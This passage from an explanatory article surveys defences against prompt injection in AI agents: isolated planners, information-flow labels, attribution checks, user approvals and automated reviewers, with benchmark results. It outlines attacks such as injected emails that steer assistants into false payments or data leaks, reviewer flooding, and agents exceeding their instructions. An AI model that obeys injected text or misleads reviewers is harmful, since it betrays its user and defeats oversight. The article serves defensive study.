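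### Comparing actions with an isolated plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) keeps the ordinary assistant, which reads everything, and adds an isolated planner that reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The planner lists the actions it expects, and the software compares each action the assistant proposes with that list. The software runs exact matches and blocks any action whose tool isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the values differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week".

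On the 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The 72.8% figure is artificially high because Gong and Deng instructed the assistant to follow any command in a tool's results, so that they could test the defence separately from the model's own resistance to such commands. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. With the judging model, the overall rate of wrongly blocked actions was 1.49%.

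The isolated planner can predict that "Pay Ben's invoice" requires a payment, but not the amount or the account. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation with almost the same example, "Pay the bill in the email". The judging model then has to decide, and it reads both the values the assistant proposed and the assistant's reasoning, which the invoice may have influenced. Outside text can't affect the isolated plan, as Gong and Deng say, but the plan settles only which tools may run. The isolated planner would have to guess which tools "Do what Ben's email asks" requires, and the software would block any it failed to guess.

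### Why marking outside text is not isolation

Many developers leave outside text in the planner's prompt but mark it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common version, called spotlighting. The developer states in the system prompt that tool results will appear between « and », and that the model must not follow instructions inside them. The software then puts those symbols around every result. This adds little overhead, needs no second model and works with almost any task.

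The notice doesn't isolate the model that chooses the actions, which still reads every word of the outsider's email. Whether the model follows the notice depends on its training. As an earlier section described, adaptive attacks got past this defence more than 95% of the time. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, people also found 265 successful attacks on it by hand. The notice also conflicts with Ana's second request, because she has asked the assistant to follow instructions that it has been told to ignore. In the two-model design, the planner doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it never reads the outsider's text.

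### The lethal trifecta

CaMeL and the other designs are for developers. Users who connect their own tools to an assistant usually can't rebuild it, but they can follow a simpler rule. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises people never to combine access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could control, and a way to send information out. An attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that has all three. Removing any one blocks this kind of theft, so Ana can give up the one she needs least.

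| What Ana removes | What the assistant can still do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Research new suppliers on the web and write to them | Help with her mail, files and accounts |
| Outside text | Send reminders based on notes she wrote herself | Help with incoming mail, web pages and shared documents |
| Ways to send information out | Summarise her mail on the screen | Sending mail, opening web pages and loading images |

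A mailbox provides the first two capabilities, because its contents are private and anyone can send mail to it. For an email assistant, it is therefore usually most practical to remove the third, the ability to send data out. Disconnecting the tool that sends mail is not enough. Willison warns that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image or follows a link, and the ReLeak attacks on Copilot used those routes.

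The rule is about stolen information, so it doesn't cover every harmful action. An outsider who wants Ana's assistant to delete her mail or pay a false invoice doesn't need to get any data back, only to have outside text reach a planner with a tool that can do the damage. To prevent those attacks, Ana has to keep the text and the tool apart, either by removing the tool or by isolating the planner.

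The software can also remove a capability partway through a task. Dongol proved that if the software withdraws every tool an injection could use when the assistant first reads outside text, and doesn't restore them during that task, an injection can't leak anything that the planned actions wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof covers assistants with a plan fixed in advance. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data. If the software withdraws the email tool even one step after the assistant reads the outsider's message, the assistant could send private data in between.

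Ana's assistant has to read Ben's invoice before it can pay him, so withdrawing its payment tool after it reads the invoice would make her request impossible. Instead, the assistant could lose web access and outgoing mail, and be able to pay only accounts Ana has already saved. The outsider then couldn't receive her data or money, though the assistant could still pay Ben a false amount.

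## Labelling outside text and checking each action against the labels

Withdrawing tools as soon as an assistant reads outside text is a blunt rule, because it applies equally to a payment to Ben whether the account number came from Ana's own list of suppliers or from a stranger's email. A more precise method records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, carries those records along as the assistant works, and checks them before every consequential action. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and worked on it for decades before anyone applied it to language models.

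The method doesn't judge an action by how suspicious it looks, because a legitimate request can look like an attack. For *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026), one author went through every attacker goal in AgentDojo and WASP, 45 by the paper's count, and for each one could think of an ordinary user who might ask for the same thing. For example, sending $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 looks suspicious, but someone moving a down payment might do it to stay under a daily transfer limit. One person's invented scenarios can't show how common such requests are, but they do show that the action alone often doesn't settle whether it is an attack. The software therefore needs to know who asked for it.

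### Labels and how they combine

Each value carries two labels. The trust label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Ana's request and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted, and Ben's email starts as untrusted. The reader label lists the people who may read the value. For an email, the software might list the sender and the recipients.

When a program or a model makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the software gives *z* the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that still respects both. For trust, one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

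T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

For readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on both lists, since anyone who reads *z* could learn something about *x* and *y*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Software can track each value through an ordinary program, but a language model mixes everything in its prompt. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. One untrusted email taints the whole prompt and every tool call the model then produces, even if the email had no effect on the output, because the software can't reliably determine whether it did.

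The system stores the labels outside the prompt, so an email labelled untrusted stays untrusted even if its sender writes that it is trusted. Ordinary code checks each action against the labels, so unlike separators, they work even if the sender completely deceives the model.

### Two rules for tool calls

Kolluri and colleagues describe two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if the model decided to make it in an untainted prompt. For a call to tool *f* with inputs *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, this means

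trust(*f*) = T, and trust(*a*ᵢ) = T for every input that has to be trusted

where trust(*f*) is the trust label of the prompt in which the model chose the call. The developer decides which inputs have to be trusted. For a payment, the account number probably should be. For an email, the recipient should be, but the body often can't be if the assistant is to summarise other people's mail.

The permitted-flow rule covers calls that send data out. It allows send(*R*, *d*), which sends data *d* to the recipients *R*, only if every recipient may read *d*:

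*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)

Suppose Ana's assistant summarises two files. One is a delivery schedule that Ana and Ben may read. The other compares suppliers' prices, and Ana and her accountant, Chen, may read it. Then

readers(summary) = {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Chen} = {Ana}

The assistant can show Ana the summary, but the software stops send({Ben}, summary) because Ben isn't on the list. It would stop the email even if the summary left out the prices, since the label depends on what the model read.

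The rule also catches ordinary mistakes like this one, where no attacker is involved. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has a similar case, in which Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. Priya's email previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to have them yet. The software won't let the assistant send Marco a reply based on both emails without a check. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the reply could go out without one.

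Each rule blocks some actions that the other allows. Permitted flow limits what a message can reveal and to whom, but it doesn't stop a stranger's email from triggering one. Trusted action alone would let the assistant send Ben the summary if Ana's own request led to the call, because Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure made from an untainted prompt is intentional. A developer can require an action to satisfy both rules, or allow it if it satisfies either. The second option is more convenient, but it lets Ana override the reader list by herself, giving no say to the suppliers whose prices are in the file.

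### FIDES

In an ordinary assistant, these rules would block Ana's payment as soon as the model read Ben's invoice. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by storing outside text in hidden variables, as CaMeL does. But FIDES hides only the data that would taint the prompt. From a list of emails, for example, the planner might receive the dates, which the mail system generates, but not the subjects or bodies.

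Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can choose to read what a variable holds. Reading untrusted text taints the prompt, and from then on the software refuses any call that needs a trusted decision. If Ana asks what Ben wants, the planner can safely read his email, since it only has to answer her. If she types "Do what Ben's email asks", the planner can read the email and work out that Ben wants to be paid, but the software will then refuse the payment.

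FIDES can also record in the label what type of answer the quarantined model gave, so a developer can let the planner act on an untrusted "yes" but not on untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, where they thought most tasks didn't need it.

The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack counts below exclude cases that the benchmark scored as successes but the researchers judged to be failures after checking them by hand.

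| Assistant | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel tasks completed | Banking tasks completed | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the planner from revealing a hostile email and then acting on it. The hidden variables mainly reduce how many legitimate tasks the checks block.

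Even so, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected assistant, averaging about 50% over the four settings compared with 84%. The ordinary assistant with checks completed 42%. FIDES's lead over it grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones would probably lose less. Some of the loss was intentional, because many banking tasks told the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the trusted-action rule forbids. Travel was the exception because many of its tools could run in a tainted prompt, so the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary assistant completed, while FIDES still had to handle variables.

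The zeros in the table depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. AgentDojo doesn't come with trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a fair way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer setting up Ana's assistant doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that developers can now try FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental label checks for Copilot's command-line program, though these cover only some tools.

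### Wrong labels and trusted accounts

Kolluri and colleagues say the guarantee requires correct labels, correct policies, and a trustworthy user, planner and tools. Labels can easily be wrong. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Agent Framework, the software treats its results as trusted and public. An unlabelled mail tool would therefore give a stranger's email the same trust level as Ana's own request. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted instead. That seems much safer, but it would block more actions until somebody labelled the tools.

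Reader lists can be wrong too. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. In that case the software would block a harmless message.

A trust label records where text came from, which doesn't always show who wrote it. According to Microsoft, GitHub's tool server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. This is convenient because outsiders can't normally write there. But if a colleague pastes an outsider's hostile bug report into a private repository, the report is labelled as trusted too.

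Hijacked accounts are a harder problem. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but if a developer labels all authenticated mail from Ana's known suppliers as trusted, a thief who has broken into Ben's mailbox can send mail that gets the same label, because it comes from Ben's account. It would be safer to trust the address but not the contents.

Software can also lose a label. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that stores a confidential sales forecast in its long-term memory and retrieves it three days later for a report. If the software didn't save the label with the forecast, the later session has no record that the forecast was confidential. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, saves the labels and then searches the assistant's logs for signs that a source influenced an action. On 400 test cases it scored 0.928 on a scale where 1 means no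 misses and no false alarms, against 0.522 for a tracker modelled on FIDES. The researchers wrote the test cases around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for, which probably raised its score. NeuroTaint also runs after the assistant has acted, so it can be used to trace how a forecast leaked but can't prevent the leak.

### What a permitted action can still do

An action can pass both rules and still do harm, because false content can get through, as in the two-model design. A stranger's email can make the quarantined model write an empty summary of Ana's mail, which then goes to her business partner as she asked. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer could also require the message body to be trusted. That would block the false summary, but it would also block every honest summary of mail from other people.

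The effectiveness of label checks depends heavily on which inputs have to be trusted. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tested simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL on nine legitimate tasks and eight attacks, with perfect records of where each value came from. The FIDES version blocked three of the legitimate tasks and missed five of the attacks. In those five, a value from a tool's results ended up in an input that carries authority, such as the destination of a payment. The CaMeL version missed no attacks but blocked six of the legitimate tasks. The paper's remedy is to decide separately for each input whether untrusted data may fill it, which requires someone to classify every input of every tool. FIDES as published can apply separate rules to inputs such as an email's recipient, so the five misses are better evidence against a coarse policy than against the system.

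Information can also leak through the choice of action. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to accept Ben's offer only if she has more than €10,000 in the bank. The acceptance doesn't mention her balance, but if Ben knows the condition, he can work out that she has the money. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers data that flows directly into a message, but not what somebody can infer from the fact that the assistant sent it. They considered but rejected a stronger guarantee because, once the assistant had read something private, it would in effect be barred from taking any action an outsider could observe.

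### Labels that spread too far

Without a deliberate exception, labels only become stricter. If 10% of tool results contain outside text, and the planner reads every result, the chance that its prompt is still untainted after 20 results is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Each new document can also remove people from the reader lists. Researchers call this label creep. Microsoft lists it among the known limitations of Agent Framework, where one untrusted message makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An assistant that reads its user's inbox could therefore become useless for payments within minutes.

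*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test how well dividing work among several agents confines sensitive data to some of them. The simulation used no language model. It generated tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many ended up with the sensitive label. Fewer calls ended up with the label when agents passed results directly to each other than when they sent them through a coordinator. With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, a central coordinator raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement.

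Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But in the best-connected arrangements, the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal arrangement didn't stop the labels from spreading. The simulation measured only how far the labels spread. How many useful actions a real assistant would lose depends on its policy.

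Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that the model apparently didn't use. *Sightline* (2026) reports removing 50.0% of unnecessary labels with the open model Qwen3-8B, while missing real flows in 3.9% of episodes. None of the attacks in its tests got past a trust check as a result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that record how much an output reveals about each source. Both ideas could make labelling much more practical, but they replace a guarantee with an estimate, and an attacker can search for cases where the estimate is wrong. I expect them to suit reader lists for routine office documents better than payments. The remaining option is for a person to relax a label deliberately, which the next section covers.

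### Influence is not permission

Labels track which text could have influenced an action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, try to measure which text actually did. When the assistant proposes a consequential action *Y*, a smaller model calculates how probable *Y* is given the full prompt *C*, then repeats the calculation with one part *X* removed:

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

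The system divides the result by the length of *Y*. A high value means that the action depended heavily on *X*. If *U* is the user's request and *S* is a tool result, such as an email, the system flags *S* when

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ

where τ is an adjustable margin, zero by default. If Ana asks for a summary and a stranger's email demands a payment, the payment depends on the email and hardly at all on her request, so the system flags the email. Another model then rewrites the email to remove instructions while keeping facts. The software also deletes the assistant's reasoning since it read the email, and the assistant chooses again.

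With CausalArmor, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.29% of the time on average, or 1.75% if the software left the old reasoning in place. Kim and colleagues also used DoomArena, a test in which a model plants attacks in a shop's product catalogue and tailors them to the conversation. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate there from 88.9% to 3.7%. Without attacks, the task completion rate fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and runs took 38% longer.

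Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, object that legitimate actions depend on outside text too. If Ana asks her assistant to pay Ben and doesn't type his account number, the assistant has to get it from somewhere else. They built 24 cases to test this, each with two versions in which the user authorised the same action with the same values. One value appeared in the user's request in the first version and in a legitimate tool's result in the second. They scored both versions with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using two models. With both models, moving the value into the tool's result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases.

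They also scored unauthorised versions, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. These looked worse than the authorised ones on average, so the measure does detect something real. But it separated the two poorly:

| Scoring model | Authorised actions flagged at τ = 0 | Unauthorised actions flagged at τ = 0 | Unauthorised actions caught if no authorised action may be flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
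| Llama | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The objection holds against using the score as a test of permission, but it is weaker against CausalArmor as a whole, because a flag leads to rewriting rather than refusal. If the rewriting works, Ben's account number survives and Ana's payment goes through a little late, which would explain why so few ordinary tasks failed in DoomArena. But a thief's account number on a forged invoice is also a fact rather than an instruction, so it would probably survive too. Kim and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm high-risk actions, and warn that an attacker might spread an instruction over several texts so that none stands out.

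A defence can be poor at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones and still prevent harm. Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard, which checks whether the assistant would still make a call if outside text had less control over its choice. In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But on 14 complete tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. Assistants usually returned to the authorised action after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised one. All nine times it blocked an authorised action, the assistant failed to complete what the user had authorised.

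The objection applies to labels as well, since a prompt is labelled tainted if outside text may have influenced it, regardless of what the user authorised. FIDES avoids part of the problem by labelling the decision separately from the values. The decision to pay Ben comes from Ana's request, and only the details come from his email. Labels also let a developer mark Ana's saved list of suppliers as trusted and her incoming mail as untrusted, whereas the tested version of CausalArmor treats every tool result as untrusted. The check then allows a payment to Ben's saved account and blocks one to an account number found only in an email. If Ben has changed banks, the check also blocks payment of his genuine invoice, because it has the same label as the thief's.

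## Deciding when to ask the user

When an action breaks a label rule, the software can ask Ana to approve it instead of blocking it. This combines the two mitigations, since actions that satisfy the rules run at once and every other consequential action waits for her approval. A payment to Ben's saved account would go through without a prompt, while a payment to an account number found only in an email would bring up the approval box. Text in an email can't prevent the prompt, because the model has no part in deciding when to ask.

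The combination should mean fewer questions for Ana, in the hope that she reads the ones she gets.

### Counting the requests

Kolluri and colleagues argue that studies have overstated the drawbacks of label checks. Most of these studies compare a protected assistant that gets no help from its user with an unprotected one that may do anything. But real products ask for approval before many actions even without label checks, so a fair comparison has to count how often each assistant interrupts its user.

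Let *v*(*i*) be the number of times an assistant needs the user's permission during task *i*. The first measure is the number of approvals across all completed tasks:

approvals = sum of *v*(*i*) over every task *i* that the assistant completes

The second is the task completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) ÷ (number of all tasks)

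Suppose an assistant gets four tasks. It completes two without asking the user, completes the third after three approvals, and fails the fourth. Its TCR@0 is 50%, and its TCR@3 is 75%.

The approval count leaves out failed tasks, because a real user would probably stop an assistant that kept proposing actions without making progress. An assistant can therefore lower its count by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the count is only informative alongside the completion rate.

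### Endorsing an email or approving each action

Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, an assistant designed to minimize these requests. It uses the same label checks as FIDES, but the FIDES planner isn't given the rules. That planner may read an email it could have left hidden, which taints its prompt, so a payment that would otherwise have gone through needs approval. PRUDENTIA's tool descriptions state the rule for each tool. Before reading hidden text, its planner must state why it needs the text and which tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

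In one test, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner noted that it would take no consequential action after reading the text. It then read the appointments and the email, which tainted its prompt, and answered without asking the user anything.

PRUDENTIA can ask the user for one endorsement instead of separate approvals when consequential actions will follow. Suppose Ben emails Ana a list of ten tasks that each need a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, Ana has to approve all ten actions. If she endorses the email first, the software changes its label from untrusted to trusted, the planner's prompt stays untainted, and the ten actions run without further approval. PRUDENTIA's instructions tell it to ask for an endorsement if it expects more than one consequential action, and otherwise to let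 the user approve the single action.

Endorsing an email is riskier than it looks, because Ana's decision covers everything in it, including any text she can't see, and lasts for the rest of the task. She also has to predict what a model will do with the text, whereas an approval box shows her the exact action. If the seventh item is an instruction to send the deposit to Ben's new account, separate approvals would show her an account number she has never paid. With an endorsement, the new account is one line in a list from a supplier she knows, and she may endorse the list because she recognises his name.

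Counting approvals hides this difference, since one endorsement counts the same as one approval. PRUDENTIA asks for endorsements precisely when several actions depend on the answer. That seems reasonable for ten calendar entries, but for payments, the software should still ask about each payment after an endorsement, and it should show Ana the email exactly as the model will receive it, including hidden text.

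Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar shortcut for privacy. Ana can't permanently mark a confidential document as shareable in PRUDENTIA, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. She has to approve each disclosure that breaks the rules. This is better for the suppliers whose prices are in the file, since a single click doesn't release their data to everyone.

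Security researchers also use "endorsement" for a step that needs no person. *Kaer* (2026), for example, describes a system that revises plans when one of several agents fails at its part. Software narrows the agent's report to a small data type, such as one of a few kinds of failure, so the planner can react to the kind of failure but never receives the agent's own words. The software accepts the new plan only if it satisfies the security policies or the user explicitly authorises it.

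### How many requests remain

Kolluri and colleagues compared four assistants on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The first had no labels and asked the user to approve every consequential action. The second added label checks and asked only when an action failed them. The third was FIDES, which also asked for approval when an action failed its checks, and the fourth was PRUDENTIA. They averaged the results over five runs.

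| Model | Assistant | Requests to the user | Completed with no requests (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | Label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | Asks about every consequential action | 48.6 | 32.8% | 70.1% |
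| o4-mini | Label checks | 34.6 | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2% | 75.7% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 19.2 | 59.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | Asks about every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | Label checks | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Label checks alone removed between a fifth and a third of the approval requests without changing how many tasks the assistant could finish. FIDES lost many tasks in its own tests, but those tests treated every blocked action as final. If the user could have approved blocked actions, most of the lost tasks would probably have needed only a click or two.

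PRUDENTIA's advantage grew with the strongest model. With GPT-5, it made about one request for every ten tasks it completed. With the older GPT-4o, it made 23.8 requests compared with 7.8 for FIDES, though it completed more of the tasks (61.4% compared with 56.3%). Weaker models may not follow PRUDENTIA's longer instructions reliably. PRUDENTIA is also slower. It averaged 7.9 turns on the banking tasks with o4-mini, compared with 3.4 for FIDES.

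PRUDENTIA's results on WASP look even better, but an assistant can complete WASP's tasks without reading the post, so they don't test the harder decision about when to read outside text and what to ask the user. Across 84 test cases and four models, no attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it never had to ask the user anything. Attacks diverted the assistant without labels in 15% to 61% of cases, and it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per completed task, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks in every setting, because hostile text didn't distract its planner.

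No attack on PRUDENTIA succeeded in WASP, and this result didn't depend on the user's judgement because PRUDENTIA never had to ask for approval. On AgentDojo, however, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would reject every attack that reached the approval step. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users rejected attacks at that rate, most attacks that reached the approval step would succeed, whichever assistant they were using.

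Labels should still make Ana's job easier, because they mostly remove questions about actions that no outsider influenced. A larger share of the remaining questions deserves her attention.

However, some of the removed questions would have caught mistakes. If Ana asks her assistant to pay Ben and it picks the wrong Ben from her own list of suppliers, every label is trusted, so the assistant sends the money without asking. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks, not against a model's own errors. An assistant that handles payments should therefore ask about some actions that pass the checks, at least when the payee is new or the amount is unusual.

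### What happens when the reviewer gets tired

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, do not assume a perfect user. They simulate an agent with 13 tasks and 12 tools, and grade every unauthorised action from 0 to 10. Writing a false file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, changing a machine's settings 9 and leaking confidential data 10. An attack's harm is the score of the worst action that gets through. In the hardest test, the model does whatever the attacker wants and tries every attack in a library, including flooding the reviewer with requests.

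The simulated reviewer catches a bad request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task, and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made during the task. At *L* = 0.57, the reviewer catches about 75% of bad requests at first and about 36% after ten earlier ones.

Some versions of the system also had a strict rule-checker, ordinary code that permitted only the tools and inputs the user's task needed and blocked messages that would leak confidential data. The table gives the results of the hardest test.

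| Protection | Requests per ordinary task | Attack success rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker alone | 0 | 23% | 0.69 |
| Strict checker, with approval for the most severe actions | 0.31 | 23% | 0.69 |
| Strict checker, with approval for tainted actions as well | 0.57 | 9% | 0.26 |
| List of permitted tools, with the same approvals | 0.57 | 75% | 5.92 |
| The same approvals, with no checker | 0.60 | 100% | 10.00 |

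Asking the user to approve the most severe actions did not reduce harm, because the checker had already blocked every bad action of that kind. The attacks that got past the checker used permitted actions with false or harmful content, such as a false report or an expected email containing a phishing link. A person can sometimes judge such content, which is hard for code to do, so having the user review tainted actions reduced the harm from 0.69 to 0.26.

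Without the checker, the reviewer failed completely. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of attacks, because the attacker could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

When Aljumaily and colleagues dropped most requests about untainted actions, the total number of requests fell by a third. Harm also fell slightly, because the reviewer was less tired. This depends on the labels being right, though. With a weaker checker and no working labels, dropping these requests raised the share of attacks that led to a severe action from 1.7% to 7.7%.

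The harm scores are somewhat suspect because they depend on the tool used. A false report scores 3 whether it misstates a lunch order or the pressure in a pipeline. Even with an average score of 0.26, someone who acts on a false report could be seriously harmed.

### Capping the number of requests

A cap limits how often an attacker can try the reviewer. After a set number of requests in one task, the software refuses any further action that needs approval, without showing it to the user. Aljumaily and colleagues tested caps with and without the strict checker:

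| Requests allowed per task | Average harm with the checker | Average harm without it | Ordinary tasks completed without the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| No cap | 0.24 | 10.00 | 99.5% |

A cap of one or two makes a large difference when the reviewer is the only protection, but a cap of eight is almost worthless because most attacks succeed before reaching it. Even the tightest cap allowed far more harm than the checker did without a cap, so a cap can supplement the checker but can't replace it.

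The cap applies to one task, so an outsider can try again when Ana starts the next one. An outsider could also use up a cap of two with hostile text that makes the assistant propose two pointless actions, and the software would then refuse Ben's genuine payment. If the software told Ana that she had reached the limit and listed the texts the assistant had read, she could at least start again without the bad email.

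These results come from a simulated model and a simulated reviewer, whose tiredness follows a formula that the researchers chose. The researchers also ran a smaller test with two real open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each faced 156 attacks per defence. With the strict checker, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, respectively, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. Every success came from a single task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

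The real-model test included no human reviewer, no tracking of tainted actions and no cap, so it supports the claim about the checker but does not test the claims about people. Even the support for the checker is partly circular, because the researchers used the same list of authorised actions to set its rules and to judge whether an attack had succeeded. The attacks were also fixed, and both models are far weaker than current ones. It is still plausible that a checker should come first, because this follows from simple arithmetic about repeated tries, but the exact figures, such as the fall from 0.69 to 0.26, are much less certain.

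### Reviewers that never read the email

A second model could also answer most of the approval requests for Ana. It doesn't tire, but outside text could mislead it just as that text misleads the planner. Anthropic addresses this by applying context isolation to the reviewer. In Claude Code, the main model reads web pages and files as usual, while a separate model that never receives them decides whether the main model's actions may run.

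Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that fixed rules written by the user or an administrator are checked first. The software then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else to the reviewer. The reviewer's prompt contains the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups, but not the results of those calls. If an outsider's email made a similar assistant propose a payment, the reviewer would receive Ana's question about unpaid invoices and the proposed payment, which she never mentioned, so it could detect the mismatch without reading the email.

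Isolation also removes evidence that the reviewer could use. In Anthropic's example, a user never names the job "abc123", so the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Likewise, if Ana asks her assistant to pay Ben's invoice, a reviewer of this kind can't determine whether the account number came from Ben or from a stranger. Labels record the source of a value. Claude Code lets developers attach notes to a tool's result for the reviewer to read, so a developer could pass on a value's source without the text itself.

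The isolation is also incomplete. If the agent copies a stranger's sentence into an email or a command, that sentence becomes part of a tool call that the reviewer reads.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first check favours blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that this check flags. In Anthropic's published tests of the original design, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

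In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, a later version of the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so using both reviews for every command would have caught 943 in total. Human review would add more if the person were careful and had something to lose, but it adds very little when the person is tired.

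The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. With the reviewer on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. This shows little about how well the reviewer works, because the average attack success rate was only 0.09% with it off. The attackers had also prepared their texts against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models tested.

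OpenAI made the opposite choice for its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally receives relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages, and it can look up more information. It could therefore trace an account number to a particular email, but a hostile email could also reach it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer refused 99.3% of simulated injections that tried to steal data or run hostile code, and 90.3% of simulated cases where the agent went too far on its own. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee.

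Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with this reviewer and 19.03% without it. This result doesn't show which design is better, because the underlying models differed so much in their baseline vulnerability to the attacks.

Either design greatly reduces the number of questions that reach a person. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The automated reviewer refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of them, so only three actions led to a question for the user, instead of 720.

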